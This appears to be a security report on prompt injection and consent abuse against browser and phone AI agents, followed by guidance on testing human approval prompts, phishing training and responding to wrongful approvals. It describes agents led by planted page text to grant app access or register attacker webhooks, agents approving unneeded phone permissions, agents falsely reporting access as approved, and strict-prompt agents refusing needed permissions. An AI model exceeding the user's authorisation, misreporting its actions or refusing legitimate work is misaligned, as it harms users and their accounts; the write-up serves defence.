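Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested agents on a purpose-built website with two kinds of task. In one, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and text planted on the page led the agent to a consent screen. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish setting up a service but did not say where its data should go. The planted text supplied an address for a webhook, a setting that makes a service keep sending an account's events to a web address.

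With no defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. They granted an app access in 53 and registered a webhook in 20. When Hossen replaced the planted text with harmless text, the agents sent no request for either action in any of 92 runs. In the summary task, the harmless version also lacked a link to the consent screen, so the agents were less likely to grant access by mistake. The webhook task is a cleaner comparison because its harmless version kept the link to the settings page.

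The consent screen marked the requested access as privileged, and the agents approved it anyway. In ten of the 53 runs, the screen also included an instruction to review the details first, which made no difference.

Hossen ran the main tests in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In side tests on a different version of the pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did so in all 3 of its runs. Hossen didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

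Newer models may resist these attacks better. In the coding tests described earlier, prompt injection almost never worked on three Claude models, even without an automated reviewer. Hossen's agents also lacked the safeguards that companies add to their own browser products. Each scenario repeated the same pages and planted text, so 73 out of 73 shows that these agents failed consistently in these situations, not that every such attack would succeed.

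### Telling the agent not to approve

The simplest defence is to tell the agent that only the user's task can authorise access. When Hossen added an instruction that stated this policy in full and described web page text as untrusted, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Hossen also tried the instruction on another version of the pages, which contained labels showing which content was untrusted and used more standard consent wording. All the results below are for Claude Haiku 4.5:

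| Defence | Attacks completed, pages without labels | Attacks completed, pages with labels | Authorised grants completed, pages without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check by the service | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With only ten runs, the true rate behind the 7 of 10 could be from about 35% to 93%. But a developer who tested only the labelled pages would have thought the instruction worked well. Real attackers don't label their text as untrusted, so a test should leave such clues out.

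An instruction is a weak barrier because the model may follow the attacker's text instead of the policy. The check in the last row of the table doesn't depend on the model.

### Checking a grant against the user's task

Hossen's defence has the service compare each request with what the user asked for:

1. Before the agent opens any page, software records which app, account and scope the user's task authorises. If the task doesn't mention granting access, the list is empty.
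2. The service receives this list through a channel that web pages can't alter.
3. The agent starts work. If it tries to approve a consent screen, the service looks up the details of the request in its own records.
4. The service completes the request only if those details match the list. Otherwise, it returns an error.

Suppose a man asks an agent to connect a scheduling app to his work account so that the app can read his calendar. The service would handle two possible requests like this:

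| | App | Account | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the task authorises | Scheduling app | Work | Read calendar | |
| Matching request | Scheduling app | Work | Read calendar | Allowed |
| Non-matching request | Scheduling app | Work | Read calendar and mail | Refused |

The second request exceeds what the man authorised, so the service rejects it without having to judge whether the app is trustworthy or why the agent clicked. If he wants the app to read his mail, he has to give the agent a new task that includes it.

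Hossen's test version would have allowed the second request because it compared the app and the account with the user's task but accepted whatever scope the service had on record for the request. An app's developer chooses that scope, so Hossen acknowledges that a real system must compare it with the task too.

A real system should also identify the app by its registration with the service. If it compared only names, it would let through a malicious app with a familiar name, like the "Google Docs" worm.

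With the check in place, the agents still tried to complete the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs, and the service refused every time. Some agents tried again after a refusal, bringing the total to 103 requests. In 73 other runs, where the user's task did name the action, the service allowed it every time.

The 70 refusals alone don't show that the service is selective, because the tasks in those runs authorised nothing and a service that refused every request would have got the same result. The 73 authorised runs show that the service does not refuse everything.

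Hossen also ran a harder test, in which the user authorised access to one account and the consent screen requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service blocked each attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and did not try to approve the request.

### What the check depends on

The service has to know that an agent is using the session and receive the terms of the user's task. Hossen's test server received both directly. A company that runs agents on its own applications could give them the same information, but an outside email provider would need an agreed way to receive the terms and a reason to trust them. If the agent wrote the terms after reading a hostile page, the attacker could choose what they authorised.

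A webhook request contains the full address, so software in the agent's browser could check it without the service's help. A consent request is harder to check in the browser because its details may be stored only on the service's side.

The user's task also has to be specific. If someone asks an agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", the list is empty and the service refuses even a legitimate webhook. Hossen did not measure how often people would have to restate a vague task. If they had to do it often, they would probably look for a way to turn the check off.

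Software also has to turn the user's words into a list. In some of Hossen's runs, the list was written in advance. In the rest, a simple program recognised two fixed forms of request and treated any other request as authorising nothing. The perfect record in the authorised runs therefore doesn't show how well software would interpret ordinary requests. A mistake in interpretation could block something the user wanted or allow something they didn't.

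The check also protects only the services that use it, so an attacker could try to direct the agent to another page that grants similar access without the check.

Hossen's server had no login step. A service that required a fresh login with a passkey and fingerprint before approving access could stop an agent from finishing alone. But the user might complete the login without looking at the request, especially if the agent had described it as a routine part of the task.

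Hossen's results suggest that this is a serious risk. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step for the user. In two others, the agent wrongly reported that the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice to approve access would be granting it to the attacker's app, and a check that applied only to agents would not stop them. The service should therefore tell the user directly that it refused a request, and name the app.

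### Phone agents that grant permissions to finish a task

Agents also grant unnecessary access when nobody is attacking them. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested four models that operated Android phones, using 67 ordinary tasks in five apps. Each model ran every task four times and saw one permission request per run, of a different kind each time. One kind was for a permission the task needed, and the other three were for permissions it didn't. This made 1,072 trials.

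In one example, the user asks the agent to set a morning alarm, and the clock app requests microphone access so that people can turn off alarms by voice. The feature may be genuine, but the agent doesn't need the microphone to set an alarm. The researchers wanted the agent to refuse the request or ask the user. Three outside experts reviewed the requests without seeing the models' answers and largely agreed on which to allow.

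The researchers then added guidance to the agents' instructions. One version was a short reminder to consider whether the task needed the permission. A stricter version had four steps and an instruction to refuse anything not strictly necessary.

| Model | Unneeded requests approved: no guidance | Short reminder | Four steps | Needed requests approved: no guidance | Short reminder | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
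| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

Without guidance, the models approved between a quarter and two-thirds of the unneeded requests. Fatigue can't explain this, because each trial contained only one request. With the four steps, the models approved almost none of these requests, but they also refused most of the permissions they needed. For example, an alarm may never go off if the agent setting it refuses to let the clock app send notifications.

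The short reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen. Both kept most of their correct approvals, though each still approved about a fifth of the unneeded requests. GPT-5 became much safer but approved only about half as many needed requests as before.

A separate check by a model with strict instructions had the same problem. In a smaller test on calendar tasks, it refused all 32 unneeded requests but allowed only 4 of the 32 needed ones. With worked examples, Gemini approved all eight needed requests and none of the eight unneeded ones. With the same examples, GPT-5 approved only three of the eight needed requests, so developers have to test each model separately.

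The models' approvals seemed to depend more on whether the app fitted the task than on whether the permission did. During calendar tasks, they approved 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app, but none when the same request appeared to come from a music app.

The models' willingness to approve the same request varied with the task. The researchers had the calendar app ask for the user's contacts for an odd reason, to share music playlists. The models approved this in 6 of 41 trials during a music task but in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. In one of the calendar trials, Gemini wrote "I don't see the connection" in its reasoning but approved the request anyway to get on with the task. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

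All the requests were artificial, and the study covered only five apps and one way of building an agent. People may also disagree with the experts about which conveniences justify granting a permission. But a model that approves unneeded access to finish a task is a poor substitute for the user, even if no one is trying to deceive it.

The researchers suggest separating permission decisions from the task. Software would approve only well-tested, low-risk requests and send uncertain ones to the user. They have not tested this design.

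### What browser-agent makers do

Companies that make browser agents generally return important decisions to the user, but their rules for consent screens vary.

Anthropic has the most explicit rule. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, its browser extension needs the user's permission before "granting authorizations" in every mode, even if the user has chosen to always allow actions on a site. Anthropic also prohibits the agent from following instructions it finds in emails or web pages.

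The guide also describes a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. This is hard to reconcile with the guide's rule about authorisations, so anyone who relies on that rule should test it in this mode or avoid the mode.

In the newer version of the Claude in Chrome extension's side panel, Claude starts in a mode where an automated reviewer checks each action. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a trial feature for Macs that handles logins through the password manager 1Password. The user approves each login request with a fingerprint or other biometric check, and Claude never sees the password.

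OpenAI runs ChatGPT's cloud browser on a separate computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser couldn't sign in to websites, so a task stopped when it reached a login page. In August, OpenAI changed the browser so that it could sign in and stay signed in. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) points out that such persistent sessions make attacks on AI browsers dangerous.

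According to the current version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at a login page and the user enters the password in a secure form that the model can't see. Another model first checks the page for signs of phishing. The session then stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The cloud browser can't access accounts that are open in the user's own browser, which limits what a hijacked agent can reach.

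OpenAI designed the cloud browser to ask for confirmation before an action that could be hard to reverse or create an account commitment. That could include approving a consent screen, although the rule doesn't mention consent screens. OpenAI's guidance for its desktop app is more specific. According to *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before changing account permissions, and instructions from a website can't authorise a sensitive action.

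Google's agent can work in the user's own Chrome browser, with access to every site where the user is signed in. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over when a site requires them to accept terms of service or create an account. It also asks before using saved passwords and "aims to" ask before submitting web forms. Google doesn't list consent screens separately, so users can't be sure the agent will always stop at one.

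Google also uses a check similar to Hossen's defence. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but not the text of web pages, so an attacker can't influence it directly by planting text there. It can reject a grant unrelated to that goal without help from the service.

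But the decision still depends on a model's judgement, and the model can detect a wrong account or an excessive scope only if the description includes those details. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task, which could keep it away from an unrelated consent screen but not from one on a site the task requires.

Microsoft puts more of the responsibility on users by advising them to avoid using sensitive information with Browse with Copilot, its agent for the Edge browser.

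When an agent hands a consent decision back to the user, the prompt should take the app's name, the account and the scope from the service, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's text. Users can also reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate browser profile signed in only to the accounts it needs.

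## Testing an approval step and responding to a wrongful approval

An approval step can stop working without anyone noticing, because careless and careful approvals leave the same record. Whoever owns the step has to test it and plan how to respond when someone approves the wrong request.

### Five measures to keep

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person per day | Who gets too many prompts, and which app or rule causes them | Whether people still read them |
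| Approval rate | A sudden change, such as a jump in refusals after a new rule | Whether people approve dangerous requests |
| Decision time | Answers too quick for anyone to have read the prompt | Whether people who took longer were reading |
| Catch rate on planted test requests | How often people refuse a request known to be bad | How they would respond to a different attack |
| Reports of unexpected prompts | An attack that may be under way | How many people saw a bad prompt and kept quiet |

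For logins, Microsoft offers a ready-made report that counts prompts by user, app and policy. It lists misconfigured apps, overly strict policies and attacks as causes of excess prompts. The report gives the average and the median, and an owner needs both. If nine people get five prompts a day and a tenth person gets 155, the average is 20 and the median is five, but neither number shows how many prompts the person most at risk receives.

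Decision times are most informative when they are very short. At about four words a second, a 60-word prompt takes 15 seconds to read, so a median response time of one second means that most people didn't read it, though some may have recognised a familiar request at a glance. A long decision time doesn't show that someone read the prompt, because a person who took two minutes may have been doing something else.

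Reports are valuable even if few people make them. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.81% reported the email and 7.22% clicked. If people reported bad prompts at the same rate, and independently of each other, an attack on 20 employees would produce at least one report about 97% of the time (1-0.8319^20). That report helps the others only if it arrives early enough. A rise in reports may mean more attacks or more willingness to report them. Planted requests help distinguish the two, because the owner knows how many people received one.

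### Planting a test request safely

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers is a good template for testing an approval step, because it changed only the text of a prompt. In real work, though, changing the text could lead a developer to approve a command they had never seen. A safer test discards the answer to the planted prompt, runs nothing, and then shows the real prompt separately.

A login test can send a prompt that isn't tied to a real login, so approving it opens no session. *Understanding Users’ Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) used a similar method with notices that don't ask for approval. The researchers notified some of the 229 participants of a login that had never happened and gave them two days to react. If an organisation uses number matching, a test prompt can measure only refusals and reports, because the person has no number to type.

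To test app consent, the security team can register its own app. The app should discard the authorization code without exchanging it for a token, and the team should delete the grant afterwards.

Staff should know that tests happen but not when. The team that handles reports needs someone who can identify a test, or the team could treat a planted prompt as a real emergency. When the test ends, everyone who received the prompt should learn which detail gave it away and how to report a real one. Managers should not receive individual results.

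An owner comparing two prompt designs should plant the same request in both, because the choice of request can change the result more than people's attention does. Ideally, the owner assigns people to the designs at random and tests both in the same week. The owner should also count how often people refuse ordinary requests, because someone who refuses everything would get a perfect catch rate.

### How much a small test can prove

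Suppose that 7 of 50 people refuse a planted request, a catch rate of 14%. The true rate for people like them could be quite different, because 50 is a small sample. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1-p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.14), n is the number of people (50) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% intervals. The result is about 7% to 26%. More people narrow the range:

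| People tested | Refused | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| 200 | 28 | 14% | 10% to 19% |
| 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 12% to 16% |

Suppose the owner then redesigns the prompt, tests 50 other people, and 12 of them refuse (24%). Even if the new prompt worked no better than the old one, chance would produce a gap at least this big about a quarter of the time. The owner would need about 240 people for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 14% to 24%, and about 860 for each to detect a rise to 19%.

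Testing 200 people once is better than testing the same 50 people four times, because the careful ones tend to refuse every time. Each test may also make people more alert for the next one.

A small test can still answer the most important question, which is whether the approval step is enough protection on its own. Even at 26%, the top of the range, about three-quarters of people would approve the dangerous request. A team with that result has good reason to add a sandbox or a stronger login method, even though the test is too small to show whether a new prompt design has helped a little.

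### Whether training helps

Many organisations respond to a bad test result with training. Most of the evidence on such training comes from studies of phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. Those who clicked the link saw a training page if they were in four of the five groups, and only an error page if they were in the fifth. The training page was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just clicked.

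The training groups' click rate per email was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjustment for the email and other factors, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% interval 5% to 14%). The effect is real but small compared with the differences between emails. A fake notice about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while 30.8% clicked on a fake vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

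The 1.7 points may understate what a lesson does for someone who reads it. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, and more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered one and didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with, but finishing a static lesson brought no such benefit, which suggests the interactive lessons taught something. Employees also took a compulsory security course every year, but those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

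Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology company to a lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training before the test. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked or reported the email. But the untrained group had only 462 people, too few to reliably detect a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. A poster on the same research programme, listed by CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's security research centre, found that people who did interactive training reported phishing 37% more often than untrained people, a gain that the study of 12,511 employees did not confirm.

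Other studies report much larger benefits. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year, and the success rate of its simulated attacks nearly halved within six months. KnowBe4, which sells security training, reports that the share of employees likely to fall for phishing drops from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year, based on 14.8 million users. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health.

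Both results compare people before and after training, and a fall can have causes other than the training. At UC San Diego Health, one email got 17 times as many clicks as another. With differences that large, switching to emails that are easier to spot could produce a large "improvement" on its own. Comparing trained people with untrained people who receive the same emails avoids this problem.

Across the wider research, the evidence that training improves knowledge is also stronger than the evidence that it improves behaviour. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar measures by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect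 could be substantial or nothing. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, some of the behaviour studies relied on participants' own accounts, which tend to overstate how well they behaved.

The message people see after a mistake may matter more than the length of the training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking once and seeing the training page also raised the chance of clicking next time by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that appealed to their emotions, largely removed this increase.

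### How far the email results apply to approval prompts

None of these studies tested people approving logins, apps or agent actions, and much of what phishing courses teach doesn't apply to these approvals. A course may teach people to check the sender and the web address, but a push prompt has neither, and consent phishing uses the provider's real page.

The finding that probably applies best comes from *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which concluded that training works mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, because employees rarely read the material. The paper describes phishing as more a problem of attention than of knowledge, even for the people who fall for it most. Approval prompts arrive more often than phishing emails and take less time to answer, so inattention is likely to be at least as serious a problem with them.

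Training is most likely to work for login prompts, where one rule covers nearly every case. Users should refuse and report any prompt that appears when they haven't just started a login. Following this rule takes no technical knowledge. No equally simple rule exists for an agent's shell commands, and a developer who learned to recognise ten dangerous commands could still approve a dangerous script that looks harmless. An organisation with a limited budget would do better to teach reporting and spend the rest on defences that don't depend on users' attention.

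Reporting can help even when training doesn't reduce mistakes. Rozema and Davis grouped employees by the email and training they received. In 36% to 55% of these groups, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked on it. A security team that acts on the first report can protect the other employees.

### Recognising a fraudulent approval in the logs

The log entry for the approval may look normal, so investigators have to compare it with what happened just before and after. They should also ask the person who approved the request whether they started the login, meant to connect the app or wanted the agent to do what it did.

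| Setting | Typical of an ordinary approval | Suggests a fraudulent one |
|---|---|---|
| Login | One prompt, from the person's usual device and location | Several refused or unanswered prompts before the approval, an unfamiliar address, or a new MFA device soon afterwards |
| App consent | An app that colleagues use, from a known publisher, with scopes that fit its purpose | An unknown app that wants lasting access to mail or files |
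| Agent action | A command that fits the user's task | A command unrelated to the task, soon after the agent read outside material, or one that differs from the prompt |

For logins, Microsoft advises investigators to examine the IP address, location, time and result of each sign-in. The sign-in details can also show which policy triggered the prompt and which authentication methods the person used. No single detail is enough to tell whether a sign-in was malicious, since an employee on a business trip also signs in from a new place.

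For apps, the main entry in Microsoft's audit log is "Consent to application". Its IsAdminConsent field shows whether an administrator approved the app. An unexpected administrator approval is urgent because it may cover the whole organisation. Security Risk Advisors recommends looking for consents that combine sensitive scopes with "offline_access", the permission that provides a refresh token, and suggests checking whether the app is new to the organisation. Both signs are common among legitimate apps, so they justify an investigation but don't prove an attack.

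Red Canary, a security company, illustrates the difficulty with the case of an employee who gave a ChatGPT app access to their email. Investigators had to find out whether the employee meant to grant access, whether the app came from OpenAI, and whether the organisation allowed it. The case turned out to be harmless, but the steps resembled those in a real attack Red Canary had seen.

Microsoft warns that a consent entry can take 30 minutes to 24 hours to appear in the audit log. The entry will be there only if the organisation had turned auditing on before the attack.

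For each action an agent takes, a log should record the exact command, the text of the approval prompt, what the agent had just read, and whether a person, an allow-rule or an automated reviewer let the action run. Without the prompt's text, investigators can't tell whether the person ignored a clear warning or approved a misleading description.

### After a wrongly approved login

The attacker may be using the account already, so the organisation has to cut off access before it investigates. Microsoft's guidance sets out these steps:

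1. Disable the account. If that isn't possible, reset the password, and don't email the new one, because the attacker may be reading the mailbox.
2. Revoke the account's sessions, so that the attacker has to log in again.
3. Check the devices and methods registered for MFA, and remove any the owner doesn't recognise.
4. Review the apps connected to the account and its administrator roles.
5. Look for mail forwarding and inbox rules, including hidden ones, that send copies to the attacker or keep replies out of sight.
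6. Reset the password before turning the account back on. Delete any app passwords too, since a reset doesn't cancel them.

The check on MFA devices is easy to forget, but skipping it can undo the other steps, because the attacker may have enrolled their own device, as happened at Cisco.

Responders should also keep their discussions where the compromised account can't reach them. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider searches victims' Slack, Teams and email for signs that anyone has noticed the intrusion, and that its members frequently join the calls where staff plan the response. Responders should confirm who is on a call before discussing the intrusion.

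### After a wrongly approved app

Changing the user's password may leave the app connected, so the organisation has to remove the app's own access. Microsoft recommends disabling a malicious app instead of deleting it, because a deleted app can return if another employee approves it. A disabled app can't get new tokens, and nobody else can grant it access.

The team should then remove the grant and revoke the refresh tokens. Elastic's *Possible Consent Grant Attack via Azure-Registered Application* advises doing this for every user assigned to the app, not just the one who reported it. An access token the app already holds may keep working for about an hour. According to Security Risk Advisors, Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation can cut that delay to minutes.

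The team should then find out what the app did while it was connected. If it could read mail, the attacker may have any password or key in the mailbox, so the team should replace them all. The team should also look for forwarding rules, messages sent in the employee's name and other apps the attacker added.

Some malicious apps will go unreported. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* therefore recommends that organisations with many apps and users review their grants every week. A reviewer can start with the permissions attackers want most. Microsoft's incident response team found that 99% of consent phishing attacks used some combination of access to mail, contacts, mailbox settings, people, files and notes.

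### After a wrongly approved agent action

The same principles apply to an agent, but it may have changed files, used credentials and contacted outside services within a few seconds. A reasonable order is:

1. Stop the agent, along with any programs, scheduled tasks or other agents it started. If it is still sending data, disconnect the computer from the network.
2. Save the session log and a copy of the changed files before cleaning up.
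3. List the credentials the agent could read, including those in settings files. Replace any that it may have exposed and cancel the old ones at the service that issued them. Deleting a key from a file doesn't stop someone who has copied it.
4. Inspect the changes. Git shows edits to the files it tracks, but not a new scheduled task, a changed setting elsewhere on the computer or an email the agent sent.
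5. Remove any allow-rule that the approval created, and find the text that misled the agent. Otherwise the next session may read the same text and repeat the action without a prompt.

It is safer to replace keys that give access to live systems or customer data before investigating whether they leaked, because the log may not show everything a script did. Every program that uses an old key will stop working until someone updates it.

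### Why blame discourages reports

The person who approved a bad request is often the first who could notice the mistake. They may remember tapping "Yes" too soon, or see that the document they expected never opened. If they report it at once, the security team may be able to end the session before the attacker registers a device, which took less than ten minutes in some attacks. An employee who expects a reprimand has a reason to say nothing.

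Blaming the person who approved the request also treats a common mistake as a personal failing. More than half of the employees at UC San Diego Health clicked on at least one simulated phishing email, and more than four in five of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Disciplining whoever happened to receive the real attack would leave the next person just as likely to approve it. A person's response to a single planted request is also poor evidence of how careful they are, since careful people sometimes approve one and careless people sometimes refuse.

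CREST, a British centre for security research, found that punishments and enforced training harm employees' wellbeing when they follow simulated phishing. Simulations followed by brief training changed behaviour without that harm. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their employment.

Some evidence supports imposing consequences on people who fail a test. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which training reduced clicks no more than emails that only warned of consequences for future failures. Hydari and colleagues found that people who engaged with the training page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that mistakes had no consequences. But warnings that prevent a few clicks may also discourage reporting, and these results don't show whether they do. Hydari and colleagues' results suggest that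 a page telling people how to report would be a safer remedy.

An organisation should tell staff in advance that approving something by honest mistake will not count against them if they report it promptly. Managers have to keep that promise even when the mistake is expensive. The organisation can still discipline someone who took a bribe or hid an approval they knew was wrong.
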